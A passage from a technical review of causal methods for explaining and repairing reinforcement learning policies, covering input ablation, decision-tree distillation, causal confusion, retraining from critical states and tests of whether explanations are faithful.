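4. Rebuild the chain, since the altered policy may reach different states, and calculate the probability again.

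The difference is the effect of removing that input, with no sampling error. COOL-MC also offers two other tests.

| Test | What changes | What the analyst measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting an input | Its weights become zero in every state | The probability of an outcome |
| Permuting a feature | Its values are shuffled among the states | How often the policy's action changes |
| Swapping an action | Another action replaces it wherever the policy chooses it | The probability of an outcome |

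Permutation leaves the network intact and can rank the features separately for each state. But it measures only effects on actions, so a feature can rank highly because it changes many actions that don't affect the outcome. Like the marginal method of hiding features, it can also create combinations of values that never occur. The weakness of cutting an input is that the network then behaves exactly as if that input were always zero, and zero may be a meaningful value.

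### Ordering platelets

Blood platelets last only about five days, so a blood bank can waste them by ordering too many or run out by ordering too few. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to place daily orders based on the day of the week, the stock of each age and any pending order. The policy could reach 5,209 states, compared with about 1.7 million in the full model. It had a 2.9 percent probability of running out within 200 steps and a 1.1 percent probability of filling the storage.

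Cutting the input for the freshest stock raised the probability of running out from 2.9 percent to about 33 percent, an increase of 1,048 percent. Cutting the input for the next freshest raised it to about 29 percent, an increase of 883 percent, so the policy clearly depends on both inputs. Cutting the input for the oldest stock had the largest effect on the probability of full storage, but that probability only rose from 1.05 percent to about 1.4 percent, an increase of 37 percent.

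Cutting either of the two oldest stock levels made running out slightly less likely. Gross suggests that these inputs add some noise to the policy's decisions. Another explanation is that the altered network always receives zero for that stock level, so it orders more. This would make shortages rarer and full storage more common, which is the pattern Gross found. Fixing the input at its average value instead of zero would help decide between them.

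Removing the input for pending orders had no effect. In the model's equations, each order arrives as fresh stock before the policy places the next one, so when the policy makes a decision, the input adds no information beyond the fresh-stock count. It is therefore redundant for any policy. Gross instead takes the result to mean that this policy has learned to get enough information from the stock levels.

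For the action swap, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy ordered 14 units in 11.8 percent of its reachable states, but the probability of running out fell only from 2.9 to 2.87 percent, and the probability of full storage from 1.05 to 1.03 percent. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when stock is already plentiful. That is plausible, but the swap may also have had little effect because the policy seldom visits these states, or because it can make up for a small order on the next weekday. Platelets can also expire when storage isn't full, so the test doesn't show that the larger orders are pointless or harmless.

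The policy was also far from optimal. According to Gross, the best possible policy would have about a 3 in 10 billion chance of running out and would never fill the storage. The results describe which inputs this network uses, but a better policy might use others.

### A perfect score in sepsis treatment

The second case study shows why an analyst might examine the inputs of a policy that already performs as well as possible. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The benchmark has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 features. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

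The trained policy achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this model. Gross found that removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival probability more than removing any other input. Permutation also ranked this input first in 93.4 percent of states. Even the worst possible policy has a survival probability of 0.633, so no removal could lower it by more than about 0.24.

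Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. If so, the policy could fail on patients whose previous dose is a poor guide to their condition. The survival figure alone does not show this risk, so finding it is a success for the method.

The two tests are good evidence that the network depends on the previous dose, but they show less about how the network uses it. The network was first trained to imitate an optimal policy that the model checker had calculated from state numbers, without any clinical features. To imitate that policy, the network had to tell 716 fixed states apart, and the previous dose may simply have helped with that. A more direct test would vary the previous dose while holding the other inputs fixed, and check whether the new dose follows it. The benchmark's creators also warn against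 using it to guide medical practice.

### Translating a network into a tree

A policy with fewer inputs is still a neural network. A decision tree is easier to follow because it is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pole's angle is below a certain value, ending in a "leaf" that contains an action. Ringer and Tokic (2026) built such trees in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* by recording trained networks' actions in many states and fitting a tree of up to 1,024 leaves to predict those actions. The table gives average returns for some of their tasks.

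| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 | 236 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this first translation lost 44 percent of the return, before any pruning. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves is probably to blame. A tree that runs so much worse than the network can't fully explain why the network runs well. In LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network it was meant to copy, and they suggest that the network was overfitted. The improvement is useful if the goal is a better lander, but it also means that the tree must differ from the network in some decisions that matter.

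The translation only imitates the network's choices, so it can misidentify the feature the network uses. If a policy responds to the floor's colour, but ice and a pale floor always occur together in the recorded states, a tree fitted to that policy might test for ice instead. The tree would match the policy in every recorded state but explain its choices incorrectly.

### Pruning by tested edits

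A tree with 1,024 leaves is too large to read as a whole. The best of the three pruning methods that Ringer and Tokic tried removes parts of the tree and checks the return:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. Keep the edit if the return is high enough. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
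5. Merge neighbouring leaves that now contain the same action, which changes nothing about the tree's behaviour.
6. Recount the visits and repeat until no node can go.

The test in step 4 is necessary because a rarely visited node can still be vital, like a driver's response to an emergency. If R₀ is the return of the original tree and R the return after the last accepted edit, the next tree must achieve at least

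$$R_{\min} = \min\bigl(\max(R - \delta|R_0|,\ R_0 - (1-\varphi)|R_0|),\ R_0 - \delta|R_0|\bigr)$$

Here δ limits the loss from one edit, and φ sets a floor on the return across all edits. For example, if R₀ is 200, δ is 0.05 and φ is 0.8, each edit may lose up to 10 points, but the return may never fall below 160. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses the lower of these two limits instead of the higher, which would remove the floor, so anyone reusing the method should follow the main text.

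In CartPole, the last pruning step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its return. The results for LunarLanderContinuous were less steady.

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, and kept 87 percent of the original tree's return with 3 percent of its leaves. Ringer and Tokic suggest that such recoveries happen because pruning can remove overfitted branches. Luck may also have contributed. If the spreads are standard deviations and each average came from 100 episodes, the standard errors would be between 9 and 16 points. The best score among many trees is also likely to be partly luck. Running the 32-leaf tree on fresh episodes would give a fairer estimate of its return.

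Unlike the translation, pruning does use causal evidence, because it measures how each edit to the policy affects the return. But the edits are made to the tree, so finding that the tree doesn't need a test for velocity doesn't show that the network ignores velocity.

One way to avoid this problem is to do without the network. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) does this by searching directly for the best small tree, running candidates in the environment. The analyst lists the allowed tests and limits the tree's size. With n tests per tree, P possible tests and A actions, there are up to Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹ trees of a given shape. With three tests per tree, 30 possible tests and two actions, that is 432,000.

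The search can skip many candidate trees. Suppose a tree tests whether a feature is at least 1, and during the run the feature is always either below 1 or at least 2. Raising the threshold to 2 would produce the same run, so the search doesn't need to try it. Demirović and colleagues guarantee that the final tree is the best within the chosen limits, provided the environment is deterministic and the agent begins in one of the specified starting states. Because the tree is itself the policy, it can't misrepresent the policy, but it also can't explain a network that has already been trained.

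### Slanted boundaries and two rules for a car

An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it needs many tests to approximate a sloping boundary. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, use tests on weighted sums of features, and put a linear formula for a continuous action in each leaf. For each split, they look for the boundary that minimises

$$\frac{N_L}{N}\,\text{MSE}_L + \frac{N_R}{N}\,\text{MSE}_R$$

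N is the number of states, N_L and N_R are the numbers of states on each side of the boundary, and the MSE terms are the mean squared errors of the best linear formula on each side. The method then merges adjacent regions if one formula fits them nearly as well as two, and drops features that hardly improve the fit.

Their example is Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. The resulting policy has two rules. If at least one of three boundary tests on position x and velocity v is true, the force is 0.8x + 0.4. Otherwise, it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. ORCAID scales features to lie between 0 and 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative, and the policy is mostly a boundary between pushing right and pushing left. It performed as well as the original network. The policy is more complex than "two rules" suggests, since Lopez-Miguel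 and colleagues count 16 components, including the coefficients in the tests and formulas.

Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's rules generally kept at least as much of the network's return as those of three other methods, with smaller models than its closest competitor, Cubist. Cubist did somewhat better in HalfCheetah, but the difference was within the margin of error. ORCAID took about 30 minutes to fit its rules there, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

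ORCAID is also an imitation method, but its data collection includes a kind of intervention. It groups the states the agent visits, adds independent noise to the continuous features of each group's centre, and records the network's action in the altered state. This is meant to keep the rules accurate when small errors take the agent off its usual path. But the noise also partly separates features that normally vary together, which makes it easier to tell which one the network uses. Binary features receive no noise, so ice and a pale floor would still always occur together in the samples.

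Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the rules to experiment on the network. They flipped the sign of a feature in a rule's condition, forced the agent to follow the mirrored rule wherever it applied, and measured the return. In Swimmer, a simulated chain of segments that swims by bending, this improved the return in 61 percent of attempts, by up to 4.2 percent. One improvement suggested that the network had not fully learned that a stroke that works on one side should also work on the other. This is causal evidence about the network because the experiment overrides its decisions and changes nothing else. Using better rules did not always reveal more faults, however. In HalfCheetah, ordinary trees led to improvements in 19 percent of attempts and ORCAID in 14 percent.

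### Are smaller trees easier to understand?

Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's interpretability by its number of leaves, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the number of components in their rules. Neither paper tested whether people understood the smaller versions better. To evaluate ORCAID, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead asked six language models to rate the explanations from 1 to 5. In Mountain Car, the models gave ORCAID an average of 4.3 and ordinary trees 2.1, but in Hopper and HalfCheetah they split evenly over which was better. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet checked whether these ratings agree with human judgement.

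Ringer and Tokic write that studies with human subjects have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite two works for this, one of which is a position paper. The claim also compares trees with networks, so it isn't evidence that small trees are more interpretable than large ones. Ringer and Tokic accept that a larger tree may be easier to read if its tests use familiar quantities, and they call for user studies.

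The benefit of pruning probably depends on what the reader wants to know. In a balanced tree, following a single decision takes ten tests with 1,024 leaves and five with 32, so removing 97 percent of the leaves only halves the work. Pruning saves much more work when the reader has to check every leaf for a dangerous rule. A useful study would give people trees of both sizes and measure how well they predict the agent's next action and how often they find a planted fault.

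## Using causal findings to repair and retrain agents

Once an analyst finds a fault, such as the lopsided swing of Kekić and colleagues' pendulum policy, a developer can try to repair it. If the policy relies on the wrong feature, the developer can hide that feature and retrain. If it goes wrong at a certain kind of decision, the developer can train it more on those decisions. Both repairs usually involve more training, which may raise the return regardless of how good the explanation was. To tell whether the explanation helped, we need to compare the repaired policy with one that received the same amount of training but used no explanation, or a random one.

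### When more information makes a policy worse

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on a feature that correlated with the right action in training but does not determine it, as when the gridworld policy follows the colour of the floor. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that imitation learning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recordings, is especially prone to this problem.

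"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, and drives badly. An identical network that can't see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians, and drives well.

The first network looks good in training because the light almost always matches the expert's braking. Suppose the expert drives for 200 steps and brakes for 20 of them in a row. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong only at the first braking step, before the light comes on, and at the first step after the braking ends, so it predicts 99 percent of the expert's actions correctly. But on the road it never brakes, because the light is off and only braking can turn it on. More recordings of the expert would not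 expose the fault, because the light accompanies braking in those too.

In 2019, de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Hopper (a hopping robot), Mountain Car, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Some policies received the expert's previous action as an extra input, shown as a digit on the screen in the Atari games. Others received random noise instead, or the ordinary screen. Policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same return, or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted unseen expert actions better but scored lower when they played.

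The same pattern appears in an earlier driving study that de Haan and colleagues cite. Policies that could see the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than policies that couldn't, but they drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4). Causal confusion would produce this result, but poor driving alone isn't enough to identify the feature responsible.

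### Choosing among candidate graphs

Hiding the dashboard is easy if we already know that the dashboard is the problem. Otherwise, each of n features may or may not influence the expert, which makes 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\ G])$$

X is the list of features, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the graph treats as causes. The symbol ⊙ means that each feature is multiplied by its entry in G, which hides the features not marked as causes by setting them to zero. The network also receives G, so it can distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is really zero. Training uses a random G each time, so the network learns to handle every combination of features.

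The recordings alone can't settle which graph is right, so the next step is an intervention. The analyst picks a graph, lets the corresponding policy act for an episode and records the return. After each episode, a linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the return, and the method picks later graphs with probability

$$p(G) \propto \exp(w \cdot G)$$

where w contains the regression weights. Features that seem to help therefore appear more often in later trials. At the end, the method keeps the features with positive weights.

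For example, suppose the driving policy earns a return of 0 when it sees neither the pedestrian nor the brake light, 10 when it sees only the pedestrian, 1 when it sees only the light, and 3 when it sees both. On average, seeing the pedestrian raises the return by 6 and seeing the light lowers it by 3, so the method keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With 30 features, the regression estimates 30 weights and a constant, while testing each graph separately would take over a billion trials. However, the regression can misjudge features that are useful only in combination.

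If an expert is available, the analyst can question them instead of collecting returns. The analyst finds the states where the candidate policies disagree most, asks what the expert would do there, and favours the graphs that best predict the answers.

In the 2019 experiments, running the policies for tens of episodes recovered most of the lost return in Mountain Car and Hopper, and the method selected the true causes in both. GAIL, an imitation method that also trains in the environment, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well in Hopper. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the method matched policies trained without the digit, and in Enduro it improved on the confused policy. Asking the expert helped in Mountain Car and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

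The experiments include a control that uses the same kind of network with every feature switched on. This network was also trained with random features hidden, so any advantage of the chosen graph must come from the choice. The control did worse than the full method in Mountain Car and Hopper, and among the Atari games it improved on the confused policy only in UpNDown. The choice of graph therefore produced much of the gain. But when the method chooses the graph by return, it uses information that ordinary imitation doesn't have. In effect, it tries different sets of inputs and keeps those that work. This is a causal experiment on the policy, but it provides only indirect evidence of what influenced the expert.

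The method also needs features that describe separate things. When de Haan and colleagues mixed Mountain Car's three inputs together mathematically, the return fell from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these tests were simplified, because the researchers had added the misleading feature themselves. It focuses on policies that copy the previous action, a common form of causal confusion. Because the misleading feature is known in this case, a simpler method can learn from recordings alone.

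Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use the fact that an experimenter can usually set the starting state. The expert's earlier actions have not influenced that state, which removes one source of misleading correlations. Their method doesn't require rewards or further questions to the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influences the expert, though it may keep some that don't. They applied it to CartPole and a simulated robot arm.

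### Testing a trained agent in altered states

A reinforcement learning agent can also learn to rely on the wrong feature when two features nearly always agree during training. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) checks for this fault before deployment. It also allows for features that are misleading in one situation but essential in another. In the paper's medical example, arm pain should not determine how urgently a doctor treats a heart attack, but it matters for an arm injury.

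Their method has five steps:

1. Find critical states, where the agent's expected return is higher than in any state it could reach with its next action. These tend to come just before a reward.
2. Train a second network that can act on different subsets of the features, as in the imitation method.
3. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value. Keep the altered state only if it is rare in the agent's experience.
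4. From each altered state, run the original policy and the policies for the different subsets for a few steps.
5. If a policy with fewer features does much better than the original, report causal confusion and recommend its features for similar states.

The comparison in step 5 is necessary because changing a feature can make the task harder or even impossible. If the new destination is out of reach, for example, every policy will fail, so the original policy's failure isn't evidence of confusion.

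Gajcin and Dusparic tested this in 2022 on a taxi that collects and delivers a passenger in a 5 × 5 grid. They added a description of the passenger that was highly correlated with the destination. To create a confused policy, they scrambled the destination input during training, so the policy learned to use the description instead. They examined 16 critical states, with an average of 8.8 altered versions of each, and found confusion in the four in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. When the destination changed but the description didn't, the confused policy failed, while a policy that ignored the description did well.

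In the second task, a car drove behind another vehicle towards a traffic light. The confused policy copied the vehicle in front and ignored the light. This works unless the other driver runs a red light, and the method found that case. The recommendation was to ignore the other vehicle at a red light but to keep watching it elsewhere to avoid a collision.

After Gajcin and Dusparic trained new policies with the recommended features, the method found no confusion in either task. This is good evidence that the method can detect a deliberately introduced fault, but weaker evidence that its recommendations are a good way to repair one. In the taxi task, the repair restored the destination input that the researchers had scrambled. In the traffic task, they also changed the training environment so that the vehicle in front sometimes ran red lights. Under those conditions, an ordinary policy with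 all the features might have learned to watch the light without the recommendations. Training one would have shown whether the recommendations were necessary.

The test can also miss faults with delayed effects, because it ran the policies for only three steps in the taxi task and one in the traffic task. It found no fault when the taxi was about to collect a passenger, although the confused policy could still go to the wrong destination afterwards. Gajcin and Dusparic also worked out by hand which states needed different features, and considered only four subsets of features for the taxi and three for the car.

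### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents playing Pong had a fault nobody had planted. In this game, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose actions in stages that people can inspect. Each agent receives a list of objects with properties such as position, then calculates relations between them, such as distances. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and a decision tree then imitates the network.

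In one Pong state, the tree chose its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to largely ignore the ball. This was because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

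The tree alone could not prove this, because it might test for the paddle where the network uses the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore changed the game. In one version, the opponent was invisible but played as usual. Both the unedited SCoBots and ordinary image-based agents dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps for the image-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that these agents were playing for sensible reasons.

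An image-based agent might also fail because it has never seen a screen without an opponent, so this test doesn't prove that it was following the paddle's height. To address this other explanation, Delfosse and colleagues used a second version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This breaks the correlation without removing an object. They cite the results from both versions as reasons to doubt the importance maps.

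The repair was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train the agent without it. The new agents could play both the ordinary game and the version with an invisible opponent. Success in the second version follows almost directly from the edit, because hiding the opponent changes nothing for an agent that never receives its position. The ordinary game is a better test of whether the edit did harm, and there the edited agents averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the unedited agents and 16.4 for the image-based ones. The edited agents won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

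All these agents trained for 20 million frames, so extra training doesn't explain the repair. The researchers also removed colours, some relations and redundant actions for the edited agents, but only removing the opponent guarantees that the policy can't follow it. The diagnosis probably mattered too, because without it a developer would have had little reason to hide such an obvious part of the game.

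Another possible repair was to reward the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues tried this because rewards in Pong are rare, and it made a beginner's winning shots about 2.7 times as frequent. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

Changes to the reward also helped in two other games. In Kangaroo, the goal is to climb to a captive baby, but the agents had learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points. With an extra reward for moving towards the baby, they completed the level. In Skiing, extra rewards raised the average score from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player. At first, a reward based only on the distance to the flags taught the agent to stop between them, so the researchers added a reward for speed. Inspecting the agent may help a developer decide what to reward, but these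 gains can't be credited to the explanation alone, because the new reward also gives the agent information that the other agents don't have.

Removing concepts can also lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the edited agents scored 69, compared with 97 for those without human guidance. A developer who removes a feature because it looks irrelevant should therefore check the return in the ordinary game as well as in altered ones.

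The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* tested CausalPPO, a training algorithm designed to ignore misleading features. For its 2025 experiments on CartPole with such a feature added, the survey reports that CausalPPO closed 99.8 to 100 percent of the gap. As with the invisible opponent in Pong, much of this success follows from the design, because a misleading feature can't affect a policy that ignores it, and the harder problem is identifying the feature.

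### Retraining from critical states

Some policies have the right inputs but have stopped improving. *RICE* (2024) retrains such policies by giving them extra practice in important states. It scores the states with its simplified version of StateMask's mask network. Retraining then repeats three steps:

1. With probability p, run the original policy for an episode, find the state with the highest score and reset the simulator to that state. Otherwise, use a normal starting state.
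2. Let the agent continue from there, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. Update the policy with PPO.

If a car often crashes at one junction, for example, starting some practice trips there gives it more attempts at the junction than starting every trip from home. The bonus then encourages it to try something new. To measure how unfamiliar a state is, one network learns to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The first network predicts poorly in states it has rarely seen, so the bonus is largest there and shrinks with experience.

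The paper gives a mathematical argument for choosing critical states instead of random ones. Let V* be the expected return of the best possible policy and V′ that of the retrained policy. Then

$$V^* - V' \le O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\|\frac{d^*}{\hat d}\right\|_\infty\right)$$

Here ε limits how much the retrained policy could still gain from a better choice at a single step. d* describes how often the best policy visits each state, and d̂ describes how often the method selects that state as critical. The last term is the largest ratio of d* to d̂ across states. If the best policy spends 10 percent of its time in a state that makes up 1 percent of d̂, this term is at least 10. The maximum shortfall is smaller when d̂ better covers the states the best policy visits often.

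The argument depends on the original policy already visiting every state that the best policy visits, and doing at least as well in every state as random actions would. *RICE* also argues that selecting critical states is equivalent to sampling states from a better policy, and assumes that better policies always have a smaller ratio.

That last assumption can fail even in the lava gridworld. On a day without ice, the best route runs along the ledge and returns 6. A policy that always takes the top route returns 4 but never visits the ledge, so its ratio is infinite. A policy that takes the ledge half the time, and otherwise walks straight into the lava, returns −2.5 on average but has a finite ratio. The limit is also loose. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies ε by 10,000, and reducing the limit on the shortfall does not guarantee a smaller shortfall.

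The experiments are more informative than the guarantee. The table gives average results from 2024 for four simulated robots and four applications. "Random states" is the full method, including the bonus, with randomly chosen states in place of critical ones. Higher figures are better.

| Task | Before | More PPO training | Random states | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
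| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Evading a malware detector | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

The explanation made little difference for the robots, where random states produced 86 to 94 percent of the full improvement and more PPO training alone produced 76 to 95 percent. The choice of state mattered much more in the four applications, where random states produced at most 42 percent of the improvement and made the network defence agent worse. The malware result is less certain than the others, because its standard deviations are about 8 points and *RICE* reports design flaws in that task.

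The explanation worked only in combination with the rest of the method. Results were poor when all episodes or none started from a critical state, and the best values of p were usually 0.25 or 0.5. Any bonus for unfamiliar states improved the results noticeably. StateMask's own retraining method, which starts only from critical states, lowered the driving score from 10.3 to 7.6. *RICE* attributes such failures to overfitting caused by practising in too narrow a range of situations.

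Better explanations led to better retraining in the robot tasks. States chosen by the mask gave the best results, followed by those chosen by two other explanation methods, and then random states. However, training the mask takes additional computation, which for network defence came to 10 million samples and about 18 hours. A fair comparison should give the other methods the same extra budget.

The agent may also already act correctly in a critical state. Braking before a sharp bend may be critical, but a driver who already does it perfectly gains nothing from more practice. *RICE* acknowledges this and suggests filtering out states where the policy has already settled on the best action. The method also needs a resettable simulator and a policy that already reaches most of the useful states. If the policy has never come near the goal, its episodes contain no useful state to start from,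 and only the bonus for unfamiliar states can help.

### Training inside a causal world model

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* learns a causal graph of the environment and uses it to train the policy as well as to explain it. The agent first acts in the real environment, and the data from these steps update the graph and the networks that predict what happens next. The policy then trains on short simulated runs, which require no further steps in the real environment.

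In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared training policies in a causal model with learning without a model on four tasks. Policies trained in the causal model learned significantly faster in CartPole and in the lunar lander task with discrete controls, and reached higher returns in Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task. In the lunar lander task with continuous controls, returns were similar, but learning was more stable with the causal model.

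Two models without a sparse causal graph did about as well as the causal model. One was a standard network that predicts every outcome from all the inputs. The other had the same design as the causal model but included every possible arrow, so comparing it with the causal model isolates the effect of the graph. The improvement over learning without a model therefore came from simulated practice, and the causal graph added little or nothing.

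The researchers wanted to know how much performance a readable model would lose, and it lost very little. They also show a theoretical trade-off, since a graph with fewer arrows is easier to read but gives the networks less information for their predictions.

The graph might still help if the environment changed. A model that predicts the number of supply depots partly from the game time could be wrong against an opponent who forces a slower start, while a model with the correct arrows should not be. Yu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which causal models generalised better than dense ones, but they tested their own model only on ordinary learning. In Pong, too, removing the opponent barely changed the score in the ordinary game and helped only when the opponent became invisible.

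## Testing whether the explanations are true

A repair can succeed even if the explanation behind it was wrong, because extra training often helps regardless of what the developer believed. A successful repair is therefore only indirect evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what determines the policy's behaviour.

An explanation can also be plausible, stable or useful without being faithful. "The car stopped because the light was red" is plausible for any car at a red light, even one that stopped only because the car in front did. An explanation that names the same feature in every state is stable, meaning that it doesn't change between similar states. An explanation that teaches people the rules of a game may help them predict any sensible player, even if it doesn't describe the policy at all. This may have happened in the 120-person StarCraft II study by Madumal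 and colleagues.

### Measures of faithfulness can disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several ways to measure faithfulness. Two of them apply to explanations that name a set of important features R:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

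For a policy, $s$ can be the probability of the action it chose. $x_R$ is the input with only the features named by the explanation, and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without those features. A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the named features are enough to produce the action, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the action depends on them.

Suppose a driving policy brakes with probability 0.1 on an empty, dry road. A red light or a stopped car ahead adds 0.7 to that probability, whether one or both are present, and a wet road adds 0.1. With all three features present, the probability is 0.9.

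| Feature named | Probability with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wet road | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The red light scores higher on sufficiency and the wet road scores higher on comprehensiveness, because the stopped car would make the policy brake even without the light. Shanklin and colleagues show that these two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree with a third measure, which compares the changes predicted from importance scores with those that occur. They conclude that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation is for. For example, an evaluator needs comprehensiveness if the concern is a broken light detector, and sufficiency to find out what is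 enough to make the car brake.

Researchers often apply the same two ideas to a whole policy. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual test removes the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measures how far the agent's performance falls. A second test removes everything else and checks that performance hardly changes. Pruning a policy applies this second test to decisions.

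Another option is to measure how often an explanation matches the policy's actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* proposes such a measure for logical rules, partly because the field relies heavily on user studies and lacks shared metrics. A mismatch counts against a rule, but a match is weaker evidence for it, because an explanation can match the policy's actions for the wrong reason, like the tree that tests for ice when the policy follows the floor's colour.

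### A stable score that ignores the policy

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* evaluated its causal importance scores partly by their stability. In its 2025 experiments, the scores varied between nearby states 96 percent less than random scores did in pole balancing, and 68 percent less in the lunar lander task. The survey reports the average, 82 percent, as a main result.

This test is very easy to pass. The random scores had variances of 0.076 and 0.074, close to the 0.083 expected from random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so almost any systematic method would be more stable. Giving every feature a score of 0.5 in every state would reduce the variance by 100 percent. The survey describes its explanations as more trustworthy than correlational ones, but this experiment compared them only with random scores.

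The scores come from a model of the environment's dynamics, not from the policy, so they may be stable mostly because the physics of a pole is similar in similar states. The model's near-perfect predictions of the next state are likewise evidence that it has the physics right, but not evidence about the agent.

The survey's experiment on CausalPPO, which is designed to ignore misleading features, produced agents that would allow a much better test of the explanations. An ordinary agent relied on the planted feature and lost over 90 percent of its performance when that feature stopped being informative. A faithful explanation method should give the feature a high score for that agent and a score of zero for CausalPPO. But the stability experiment used the ordinary versions of its two tasks.

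### What saliency maps were supposed to show

A saliency map of a video game highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. To make one, an analyst might blur a small region, mask an object or calculate derivatives for each pixel. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used these maps to explain trained agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. In all of them, the researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also inferred what it had learned. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

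Atrey and colleagues then tested three such interpretations in 2019, using versions of two Atari games in which they could change the game's state. The game drew a normal screen for each altered state. The researchers used blurring and masking only afterwards, to make saliency maps of these screens.

The first interpretation concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Agents often break through one side of the wall, and the map highlights this tunnel, which suggests that they have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere in the wall. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker on one side and stronger on the other. It also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The highlighting therefore didn't depend only on where the tunnel was.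 This is strong evidence against using the map to infer that agents aim at tunnels, but weaker evidence that they don't, because the test measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often highlighted as strongly as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by resetting the displayed score, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it and making it count down. All four changes affected the reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The highlighting stayed nearly the same, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency map highlighted something the agent depended on, but it did not show which changes would do harm.

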